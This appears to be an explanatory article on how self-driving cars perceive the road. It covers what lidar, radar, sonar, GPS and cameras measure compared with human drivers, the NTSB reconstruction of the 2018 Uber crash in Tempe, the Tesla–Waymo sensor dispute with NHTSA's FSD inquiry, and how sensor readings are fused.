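# Self-driving sensor inputs: what driving systems rely on, and why they cannot be tested on every input

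## How a self-driving car turns sensor readings into driving decisions

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can drive without a person at the controls. Its driving system is the hardware and software that perceive the road and drive the car, and its sensor suite is its full set of sensors. Makers choose among cameras, lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), radar (which uses radio waves), ultrasonic sonar for objects a few metres away, and satellite positioning. Most of these measure things that human drivers don't perceive. Several companies now run self-driving cars as robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

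Every driving system is designed for particular places, speeds, weather and other conditions, which are called its operational design domain. One company may allow its cars only onto mapped city streets in fair weather, while another includes motorways and snow. Within that domain the system has to handle whatever it encounters, and it does this largely with software that engineers trained on examples rather than wrote as rules. This makes it hard to establish which inputs the system relies on when it brakes or fails to brake, and how to test it when nobody can list all the inputs it might receive.

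### The processing chain

The classic design splits the work into six stages, each of which passes its output to the next.

The car's sensors first produce raw readings. A camera produces a grid of pixels, and a lidar produces a point cloud, which is the set of 3D points it collects in one sweep, each with a reflected intensity. Software called a detector then finds and classifies objects in these readings, typically by drawing a box around each one and labeling it, for example as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Around this point, the system also combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate of the scene, a process called fusion.

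Tracking then links detections over time. If two boxes detected a tenth of a second apart belong to the same cyclist, the change in position gives the cyclist's speed and heading. Prediction uses that history and the label to estimate where each object will be over the next few seconds. The label matters because a cyclist is more likely to move than a parked van in the same spot. Planning chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted paths, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times a second.

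Errors at one stage carry over into later stages, so a planner that works correctly can still steer the car into someone if the prediction it receives is wrong.

### Learned software, in modules or in one piece

The detector is usually a neural network, and developers increasingly use neural networks for prediction and planning as well. A neural network turns input numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into output numbers, such as a score for "pedestrian" and a score for "vehicle". It does this through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, multiplying and adding its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. During training, a computer runs the network on an example that a person has labelled, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would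 have reduced the error. It repeats this with an enormous number of examples.

Training produces a file of weights, often many millions. The file contains no explicit statements such as "pedestrians have legs." Any rule the network follows exists only as the joint effect of all the weights, so an engineer cannot learn why the car braked by looking up any one of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error, regardless of which features the network relies on. If nearly all the pedestrians in the examples stand near a crosswalk, the network may come to depend on the crosswalk to recognize them.

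In a modular design, separate programs, some learned and some hand-written, handle successive stages. Investigators can inspect the intermediate outputs after a crash, for example to check whether the detector found the pedestrian, what label it gave her, and where the prediction stage placed her future path. An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to controls. It may contain no boxes or labels, only layers of numbers with no assigned meaning. Developers can train such a model to output boxes as well, but a box on a display does not prove that the planned path depended on it.

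End-to-end designs are attractive because they don't have to reduce the sensor data to a brief summary before planning. A labeled box omits most of what the sensors recorded, such as which way a pedestrian is looking, and a planner that receives only boxes cannot recover it. Passing data between separate stages can also lose information in ways the designers did not think through, as happened in the best-documented crash of a self-driving test car.

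### The Tempe crash of March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

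The car carried a lidar on the roof, eight radars, eleven cameras and twelve ultrasonic sensors, and the system reported no fault in any of them during the trip. The car was also within its operational design domain. Uber allowed testing in Tempe on premapped routes at up to 45 mph, at any hour, in any weather except heavy rain or snow. The road that night was dry and had street lighting, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph on a loop that Uber's test cars had already driven about 50,000 times.

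The system's record of the woman runs as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label, and the sensor behind it | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
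| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same inquiry, describes two design rules that turned these labels into bad predictions. First, whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history. It then had no measured motion for the object, and in this crash it usually treated the object as standing still. Second, the label determined which goal, if any, the system assigned to the object. The system generally expected a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, but it gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treating it as static and ignoring it unless it was directly in the car's path.

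The woman was walking across the road towards the car's lane, which a few successive positions would have shown. But the system discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its label for her. When a label lasted long enough for a short history to build up, the system assumed her goal was to travel along the road, parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass to the right of what it classified as a stationary object. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

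The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the woman's observed speed to predict that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalkers. That gap in the design hardly explains why the system labeled her "vehicle" at one moment and "other" the next. The log records the classifier's outputs but not which laser returns or pixels led to them.

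Uber's explicit rules for emergencies explain why the car did not brake. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected an emergency, it held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could still avoid a collision after that second without exceeding the limits, it would brake up to those limits. Otherwise, the system would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

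The one-second suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left, when the alert sounded. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The car had been travelling at 44 mph, and most of the drop in speed came from slowing for a right turn on its route. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

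A car braking from 44 mph within Uber's two limits stops in about 41 metres, not counting processing delays. Uber's car was about 74 metres from the woman 3.9 seconds before impact and about 48 metres away at 2.6 seconds. A correct prediction at either moment would have allowed an ordinary stop, with no emergency for the system to suppress. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 20 metres away, too close to stop within those limits.

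The XC90 also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the results are an upper estimate of how well the braking would have worked.

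After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, and removed the one-second suppression. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new software correctly classified the woman at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran the test itself, the new version contained other changes, and the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. The test does not show how the revised system would have handled the next unfamiliar case. But because it used the same readings, it is the most telling evidence that the sensors had registered the woman in time and the original software had not made use of their data.

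Investigators could establish all this because Uber's system was modular enough to leave a record of labels and predicted paths. That modularity also created the hand-off between modules where her tracking history was lost.

### Sensor suites in late 2026

The main American robotaxi operators use quite different sensors. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest. Its sixth-generation suite has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones, according to Waymo (2024). The company announced the start of driverless operation with this suite in February 2026. Its older Jaguar cars carry 29 cameras and five lidars, according to the trade site Electrek. They remain in use, and Waymo plans to begin with them in Madrid, according to El Español's *La tecnología tras los coches de Waymo que llegan a Madrid* (2026).

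Zoox, an Amazon company, combines cameras, radar and lidar with long-wave infrared sensors, which detect heat, according to Scale AI's *How Zoox builds autonomous vehicles from the wheels up*. Its vehicles, which have no steering wheel, serve the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas, and in November 2026 they began carrying employees and their friends and families in Santa Monica, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

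Tesla uses cameras alone. Its two-seat Cybercab has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Condon (2026), in *A Storm of Cybercabs*, put Waymo's fleet at more than 4,000 driverless vehicles in 14 cities and Tesla's at a little over 200 in September, around the time the Cybercab launched.

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether a self-driving car needs sensors other than cameras. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, holds that cameras already capture enough information and that the hard part is extracting it. Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," and describes the company's approach as an end-to-end neural network. Waymo (2026) argues that safe AI needs equally resilient inputs, and that lidar and radar provide a backup when a camera's view is limited.

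Elluswamy could point out that the car in the Tempe crash had every kind of sensor and failed because of its software. Waymo could reply that radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, whereas she becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before. That comparison probably overstates radar's advantage somewhat, since NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the dash-camera footage suggested.

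## What lidar, radar, sonar and GPS measure, compared with what a human driver perceives

The sensors that Tesla and Waymo disagree about do different jobs. A camera records the light that reaches it, much as an eye does. Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sonar emit a signal and measure its echo, which gives distance directly. GPS locates the car but detects nothing around it. All of these except the camera work unlike any human sense, so they fail in ways that people don't learn to expect from driving.

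### Lidar

A lidar fires a short pulse of near-infrared laser light and measures the time t until the reflection returns. The pulse travels to the object and back at the speed of light, c, which is about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the distance to the object is d = ct/2. The reflection from an object 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. *Self-driving cars find their way in the world* (McCormick, 2019) gives a typical resolution of ±2 centimetres, which requires timing to within about 0.13 nanoseconds.

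The classic lidar design puts an array of lasers and light detectors on a platform that spins about ten times a second. It produces a point cloud, which is a list of positions and intensities with no colours and no surfaces connecting the points. The points in one sweep are measured at slightly different moments. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres while the platform turns once, so software has to shift the points to where they would have been at a single instant. For parked cars and buildings, the software can do this using the car's own motion, but an oncoming lorry comes out distorted unless the software also has a good estimate of the lorry's speed.

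A lidar's range depends on what the laser hits. Connected Places Catapult (2020), a British innovation agency, notes that maximum range has to be stated for a target of specified size and reflectivity. Dark paint can absorb most of the pulse, so a lidar may miss a black car at a distance where it still detects a white one. Glass lets much of the light through and reflects some of it away at an angle, so the lidar may record nothing. It may also detect an object reflected in the glass and wrongly place it behind the glass. Retroreflectors, the materials in road signs and number plates that return light straight to its source, can produce an echo strong enough to overload the light detector and make a sign look larger than it is.

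Spray and fog cause a different kind of error because their droplets scatter the lidar pulse. This produces points in mid-air and leaves less light to reach whatever is behind the droplets. A driver following a lorry on a wet motorway knows at once that the spray is not solid. A point cloud contains only positions and intensities, so software has to work out which points are water. Smoke has similar effects, and Zoox has issued a safety recall related to smoke.

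Eye safety also limits the power of most lidars. McCormick explains that they use wavelengths near 900 nanometres, which can damage the retina, so makers keep the beam weak, and this shortens the range. Lasers at 1,550 nanometres are safer for eyes and can be stronger, but they need more expensive detectors. His range of 50 to 100 metres is from 2019, and newer long-range units go well beyond it. But a longer range does not necessarily bring more detail, which a driving system needs to recognize a person.

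### How many points a pedestrian returns

Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2° (about 0.0035 radians) apart horizontally and 0.4° (about 0.0070 radians) apart vertically, and a person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall stands in front of it. Multiplying each angle in radians by the person's distance from the lidar gives the gap between neighbouring beams where they reach the person.

At 10 metres, the gaps between lidar beams are 3.5 centimetres horizontally and 7 centimetres vertically. About 14 columns and 24 rows of beams hit a person, producing roughly 350 points. At 50 metres, the gaps are 17 and 35 centimetres, and three columns of five beams produce about 15 points. At 100 metres, the gaps are 35 and 70 centimetres, and the person returns 3 or 4 points.

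The number of points is N ≈ wh/(d²αβ), where w and h are the person's width and height, d is the distance, and α and β are the two angles in radians. Because the distance is squared, doubling it removes three quarters of the points. Uber's car in Tempe was about 74 metres from the woman 3.9 seconds before impact. With the spacing in this example, a person walking alone at that distance would return about six points, though Uber's lidar had its own beam pattern.

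A healthy eye can separate details about one sixtieth of a degree apart, or 3 centimetres at 100 metres. A person at that distance covers about 1,000 patches of that size. A driver sees this much detail only when looking straight at the person in good light, but it is hundreds of times more than a lidar gets if it records 3 or 4 points on the same person. But each lidar point includes a distance accurate to a few centimetres, and no driver can judge 100 metres nearly as accurately.

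Software can gather more points by combining successive sweeps. At ten sweeps per second, 3 or 4 points per sweep add up to about 35 in a second. But a pedestrian walks about 1.4 metres in that time, so the software has to estimate her movement before it can line the points up.

### Radar

Automotive radar emits radio waves at 24 or 77 gigahertz. Like lidar it gets distance from the delay of the echo, although most units measure the delay indirectly, by sweeping the frequency and comparing the outgoing signal with the returning one. Its particular strength is speed. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo, an effect that physicists call the Doppler shift. The shift is 2vf/c, where v is the closing speed and f the radar's frequency. At 77 gigahertz, each metre per second of closing speed adds about 513 hertz. A radar can therefore measure speed from a single brief observation,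 while an ordinary pulsed lidar has to compare positions over time. (Some newer lidars, which vary the laser's frequency continuously, can measure the Doppler shift too.)

The Doppler shift depends only on motion along the line between the radar and the object. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle to that line produces almost the same shift as the kerb behind her. This is a problem because a car needs to notice people stepping into the road from the side.

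Radar also measures direction imprecisely. A beam spreads by an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres, so an antenna 10 centimetres wide gives a beam of about 2.2°. At a distance of 100 metres, that beam is nearly 4 metres across, which is wider than a traffic lane, so a stopped car and the barrier next to it can merge into one echo. In 2020 most automotive radars also measured only horizontal angles, according to Connected Places Catapult. Such a radar cannot distinguish a sign above the road from a stationary vehicle on it by direction alone. Designers can keep the car from braking for every overhead sign by giving less weight to stationary echoes, but the car may then ignore a stopped vehicle.

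A radar typically sends the rest of the driving system a list of detections, each with a distance, a horizontal angle, a closing speed and a signal strength. Some detections may be ghosts. If a radio wave bounces off a guardrail on its way to or from a real car, it travels farther and comes back from the wrong direction. The radar then reports a second car on the far side of the rail, moving in step with the real one. Such reflections are common on streets with many metal and concrete surfaces. Raising the detection threshold suppresses weak echoes, including some from real people.

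A driver sometimes mistakes a reflection in a shop window for a car, but a nearby barrier rarely makes her doubt that an object is real. Radar waves 4 millimetres long pass with little loss through fog and dust that can obscure her view, and radar keeps working in rain and snow that, as McCormick points out, can blind lidar.

### Ultrasonic sonar

Sonar units in the bumper use the same echo formula, but with sound instead of light. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second in air at 20°C, so the echo from a wall 3 metres away takes 17 milliseconds, nearly a million times as long as a lidar's. Air also absorbs ultrasound quickly, so ordinary units only reach a few metres. They are useful for parking and for detecting objects close to the car, where other sensors may have blind spots.

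A single sonar unit measures one distance and no direction. Connected Places Catapult gives a typical rate of 20 pulses per second. It also describes a minimum range, which exists because the transmitter keeps ringing after each pulse and cannot detect echoes until the ringing stops. A unit can't measure distances below about 15 centimetres, although it can detect that something is present down to about 3 centimetres.

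Temperature also causes errors. At −10°C, sound travels at about 325 metres per second. Software set to use 343 metres per second would place an object 3 metres away at about 3.16 metres. Makers can correct for this with a thermometer. Rain, fog and darkness hardly affect sonar, but a crust of snow or ice over the unit can block it.

### Satellite positioning

GPS, the American satellite positioning system, uses one-way signal delays. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver subtracts the time of sending from the time of arrival and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. The receiver's clock is much less accurate than the satellites', so its error is a fourth unknown alongside the receiver's three coordinates, and the receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for all of them. A nanosecond of timing error shifts the calculated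 distance by 30 centimetres, since the signal travels only one way.

Under an open sky, an ordinary GPS receiver is accurate to several metres, which isn't precise enough to identify the car's lane. Among tall buildings, the error can be far larger. If a building blocks the direct signal and the receiver picks up a reflection that has travelled 30 metres farther, it overestimates its distance from that satellite by 30 metres. The calculated position may then be on another street, and the receiver may not indicate any problem.

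Inertial sensors help fill such gaps. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure changes in the car's speed and heading, and software adds these up to estimate how far the car has moved. They need no outside signal, but their errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

Many cars therefore rely on stored maps for precise positioning. The software matches lidar and radar readings against mapped landmarks such as walls, trees and signposts. McCormick notes that this usually confines cars to areas that have already been mapped, and that keeping the maps current is a large task. A human driver in an unfamiliar town can keep to her lane without knowing her location to within a kilometre, because she steers by the road in front of her.

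### Cameras and eyes

The camera is the car's sensor most like a human sense. Like an eye, it focuses light onto a surface with different receptors for different colours, and it flattens three dimensions into two. The car relies mainly on the camera to read signs and brake lights, and lidar and radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

A camera image is flat, so the system has to work out distance. In the image from a camera 1,280 pixels wide that covers an angle of 50°, a 1.7-metre adult at 100 metres is about 25 pixels tall, and so is a 1.2-metre child at 70 metres. The system can usually tell them apart by where their feet touch the road, unless a parked car or a dip in the road hides the feet. Two cameras side by side can measure distance from the small difference between their images, as two eyes do, but precision falls rapidly for objects that are far away compared with the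 gap between the cameras.

An eye sees sharply only in a central area about two degrees wide, and a driver moves it several times a second to whatever seems important. Cameras spread their pixels much more evenly, and a ring of them covers every direction at once. But a driver facing a low sun can squint, lower the visor or move her head, while a fixed camera can only adjust its exposure and use any cleaning equipment the maker has fitted. Connected Places Catapult warns that cameras that capture a limited range of brightness easily saturate in direct sunlight or headlights, and that electronic noise in low light is worst when the sensor is hot.

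Cameras are subject to some errors that the human eye is not. Many camera sensors read their rows of pixels one after another, so fast-moving objects appear slanted in the image. LED traffic lights can flicker too fast for people to notice, and a very short exposure may capture the light while it is off.

### What human drivers use

Drivers don't measure distances in metres, and research on driving suggests they mostly don't need to. In the 1950s the psychologist James Gibson described optic flow, the pattern of motion a person sees while moving. When a car travels straight ahead, everything in view streams outward from the point it is heading for. A driver could in principle steer by keeping that point on the road.

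It is less clear whether people actually steer by optic flow. Rushton and colleagues (1998) asked people to walk towards a target while wearing prisms that shifted their whole view to one side. Steering by optic flow would have taken them straight to the target, but they walked in curves, as people would if they kept heading for where the target appeared to be. Driving may differ from walking. Land and Lee (1994), in *Where We Look When We Steer*, recorded drivers' gaze on a winding road and found that they looked at the inside edge of a bend a second or two before turning into it. Looking there lets them judge the road's curvature without a map.

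David Lee's *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision* (1976) contains the best-known proposal for how drivers judge when to brake. A car of width W at distance d takes up an angle of about W/d in the driver's view. At a closing speed of v, the angle grows at a rate of about Wv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels the width and leaves d/v, the time until contact if neither car changes speed. A driver could therefore judge when to brake without knowing the size, distance or speed of the car ahead. Software using lidar or radar can calculate the same time by dividing the measured distance by the measured closing speed.

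People can't detect very slow growth in an object's image. In the 1990s, Hoffmann and Mortimer estimated the threshold at about 0.003 radians per second. At that threshold, a driver approaching a stationary car 1.8 metres wide at 30 metres per second would begin to perceive the closing speed at about 134 metres, or 4.5 seconds before impact. A radar can measure the closing speed from its first clear echo, at whatever distance that comes.

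Human drivers also use information that has little to do with geometry, such as where other people are looking. When Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015) had pedestrians at a crossing either stare at approaching drivers or look past them, about two thirds of drivers stopped when stared at, compared with just over half when not. Drivers also infer from a cyclist's glance over the shoulder that the cyclist is about to pull out. A lidar point cloud contains essentially no information about gaze. Hackaday's *Self-Driving Cars And The Fight Over The Necessity Of Lidar* credits Waymo's lidar with showing which way a pedestrian is facing and what hand signals a cyclist gives. That is plausible close to the car, where a person returns hundreds of points, but hardly plausible at distances where a person returns only fifteen.

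Drivers also use what they hear and feel. Horswill and Plooy (2008) found that people watching driving videos judged the same speeds to be slower when the car's noise was turned down. Drivers hear sirens before they can see the ambulance, and they feel a loss of grip through the seat and the steering wheel. Some self-driving cars use microphones and motion sensors to detect part of this information.

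People often say that driving is 90% visual, with these other senses supplying the rest. Michael Sivak examined this figure in *The Information That Drivers Use: Is It Indeed 90% Visual?* (1996) and found no measurements that supported it, though he did not dispute that vision is the most important sense in driving. Calculating a percentage would require a common unit for the information in a glance, a siren and a skid, and nobody had one.

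### Why a point cloud defeats human intuition

When a detector misses a pedestrian in a photograph, an engineer can look at the photograph and guess why, perhaps because a dark coat blended into a dark hedge. The guess may be wrong, but it is based on a lifetime of seeing people in coats, and nobody has comparable experience with lidar data.

The engineer also sees something different from what the network receives. Display software sets a viewpoint, draws the points as visible dots and often colours them by height. Her visual system then needs very little evidence to join the dots into a body. Gunnar Johansson showed in 1973 that viewers could recognize a walking person almost at once from a dozen or so lights on the joints of an actor walking in the dark. An engineer who sees a human figure in a point cloud will naturally assume that the figure is what matters.

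PointPillars, a detector that Lang and colleagues published in 2019, sorts the points into narrow vertical columns and describes each point to its network by only nine numbers: three coordinates, the intensity, and five offsets that place it relative to the other points in its column and to the column's centre. The network may rely on any combination of these numbers that separates pedestrians from everything else in its training examples. That could be the outline of a body, the spacing of the points, the empty patch of ground behind a person where her body blocks the beams, or the intensity, which depends on how fabric reflects infrared light and not on its visible colour. A human viewer barely notices the last three, and a display may not show the intensity at all.

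If a detector correctly labels the pedestrian at 100 metres from 3 or 4 points, it cannot have used her outline, because so few points don't form one. Inspecting the points won't show whether the label depended on their height, their brightness or their position at the edge of the road, so an engineer has to change these one at a time and measure the effect on the output.

### The camera-only dispute

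The simplest argument for using cameras alone is that people drive by sight. Roads are full of painted lines, coloured lights and written signs, so a car needs good vision whatever other sensors it carries. If its software can interpret camera images as well as a person interprets what they see, the other sensors may add little besides cost. In 2019, McCormick put the price of a lidar at tens of thousands of dollars and that of a radar at a few hundred, though lidar prices have since fallen a lot.

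Human drivers prove that light carries enough information for driving in the conditions people can handle, but a particular set of fixed cameras may not record that information, and current software may not be able to extract it. Drivers also have hearing, a sense of balance and a good understanding of what other people are trying to do. People crash in fog and low sun, so a company that wants its cars to be safer than human drivers has a reason to give the cars more than human senses.

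Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also claimed in a post on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because when they disagree with the cameras it is unclear which to trust. Such disagreement is a real problem. Suppose the cameras miss a stopped car once in 1,000 encounters and the radar misses it once in 100. If the misses are unrelated and the car brakes whenever either one detects something, it fails once in 100,000 encounters, but it also brakes for false alarms from both. If it brakes only when both detect something, false alarms nearly vanish, but it fails about 11 times in 1,000 encounters, compared with once for cameras alone.

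Adding a sensor can make a car drive worse if engineers combine the readings badly, but that doesn't mean they should remove the sensor. Instead of following a crude rule, software can learn how much weight to give each sensor in different conditions.

The case for using several sensors is that lidar and radar measure distance directly, while a camera-based system has to infer it, and that the sensors fail for different reasons. How much those reasons differ depends on the hazard.

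| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun or oncoming headlights | Pixels may saturate | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected |
| Unlit road at night | Depend on headlights | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Dense fog, dust or smoke | Contrast falls | False points, shorter range | Mostly unaffected |
| Black car at night | Low contrast | Weak echo from the paint | Strong echo from the metal |
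| Guardrails and overhead signs | Little effect | Little effect | Ghosts and merged echoes |

Lidar is therefore a good backup for a camera facing the sun, but a poor one in fog. Its near-infrared light scatters from droplets much as visible light does, so Hackaday, which argues for lidar, overstates its advantage in saying that rain and fog don't affect it as they affect a camera. The multiplication that gave one failure in 100,000 is valid only if nothing causes both sensors to fail together, and fog can make cameras and lidar fail at the same time.

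Tesla's history offers limited evidence about the value of sensors other than cameras. According to Hackaday, its first Autopilot cars had one forward camera, a radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors. After a car failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky in 2016, Tesla gave the radar an equal role with the camera in detecting obstacles. It dropped radar in 2021 and announced the removal of the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Hackaday says that crashes rose significantly after Tesla dropped radar, but it gives no rate per mile, and the number of Teslas on the road was growing quickly at the time. Hackaday also cites Waymo's better record, but Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in their maps, software and the places they drive, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of lidar.

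### The federal investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

The most direct official inquiry into the limits of cameras concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA set out to determine whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond properly, to look for similar crashes, and to assess any updates Tesla had made.

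NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed that stage on 18 March 2026. Its findings are in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

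Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes there may be other crashes it doesn't know about, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. Tesla has said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which vehicles.

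The agency then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is often the last stage before a safety recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The number of vehicles covered grew from about 2.4 million to an estimated 3,203,754 (NHTSA, 2026).

On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far away Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed in each. It also asked for everything behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", including emails, test records and any connection with design changes. Tesla had handed over the document earlier in the inquiry, and the agency considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limitations of a camera-only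 system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request as aimed directly at the decision to remove radar.

That reading may prove right, but a title is weak evidence for it, and the document's conclusions aren't in the letter. NHTSA alleges that FSD failed to detect its own impairment and warn the driver in time, which is a narrower defect than a lack of radar. Better warnings could fix that in a supervised car without any new sensor. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it would have to slow down or stop by itself.

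Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an article about another Tesla crash on 13 October 2026, still described the investigation as under way.

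## How the system weighs one sensor against another

Musk objects to lidar and radar because it is unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. Any car with several kinds of sensor has to resolve such disagreements many times a second. The stage at which its software combines the readings largely determines how it resolves them and whether anyone can check the result.

### Combining raw data, features or detections

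Software can merge the raw data before it looks for objects. One common method projects each lidar point onto the camera image and gives the point the colour of the pixel it lands on, or a label such as "road" or "person" that an image network assigned to that pixel. A single detector then looks for objects in the resulting points. This method discards most of the image because it keeps only the pixels that lidar points land on. In the earlier example of a camera 1,280 pixels wide, an adult at 100 metres fills roughly 180 pixels but returns only 3 or 4 lidar points.

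*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) points out that merging at this level also requires knowing exactly where each sensor is pointing. If the camera has turned by 1°, a lidar point 50 metres away is given the colour of something nearly 90 centimetres to one side, so a point on a pedestrian may take its colour from the wall behind her. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found drifts of 0.5 to 2° in vehicles in use.

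Most recent research detectors instead combine features, the numbers a network calculates on the way to its output. One network processes the camera images and another processes the lidar point cloud, and both arrange their features on the same overhead grid of the car's surroundings. MambaFusion, a detector from Narayanan and colleagues at Qualcomm, uses a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide and holding 256 numbers. Later layers merge the two sets of features and find objects in the result.

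Engineers can also give each sensor its own detector and merge the resulting bounding boxes. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, processes camera and lidar data separately in this way. Investigators can use a log of the separate detections to see what each detector found. But each detector discards weak evidence before the merge. If a pedestrian is faint in both the image and the point cloud, both detectors may miss her, even though the two faint signals together might have been enough to detect her.

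### An explicit rule: weighting by inverse variance

When two detectors each report a distance, engineers can write down exactly how to combine them. The standard rule gives each measurement a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its typical error (its standard deviation) and σ² is its variance. If the camera measures d_C and the lidar measures d_L, the combined distance is

d = (d_C/σ_C² + d_L/σ_L²) / (1/σ_C² + 1/σ_L²)

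Suppose the camera puts a stopped car at 42 metres with a typical error of 4 metres, and the lidar puts it at 40 metres with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The system weights each reading by one divided by the square of its typical error. The camera's weight is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the lidar's is 1/0.01, or 100, which is 1,600 times as large. The weighted average is 40.001 metres.

The rule gives the weighted average with the smallest error. If the camera gets a share w and the lidar gets 1 − w, and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the average is w²σ_C² + (1 − w)²σ_L². This is smallest when w = σ_L²/(σ_C² + σ_L²), which is the share that inverse-variance weighting gives the camera. The derivation assumes that the stated variances, σ_C² and σ_L², are correct.

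Now suppose smoke drifts across the road and reflects the lidar's pulses at 15 metres. The camera still measures 42 metres, but if the lidar's stated error stays at 0.1 metres, the rule gives that reading almost no weight. It puts the stopped car at 15.02 metres, and the driving system may brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there.

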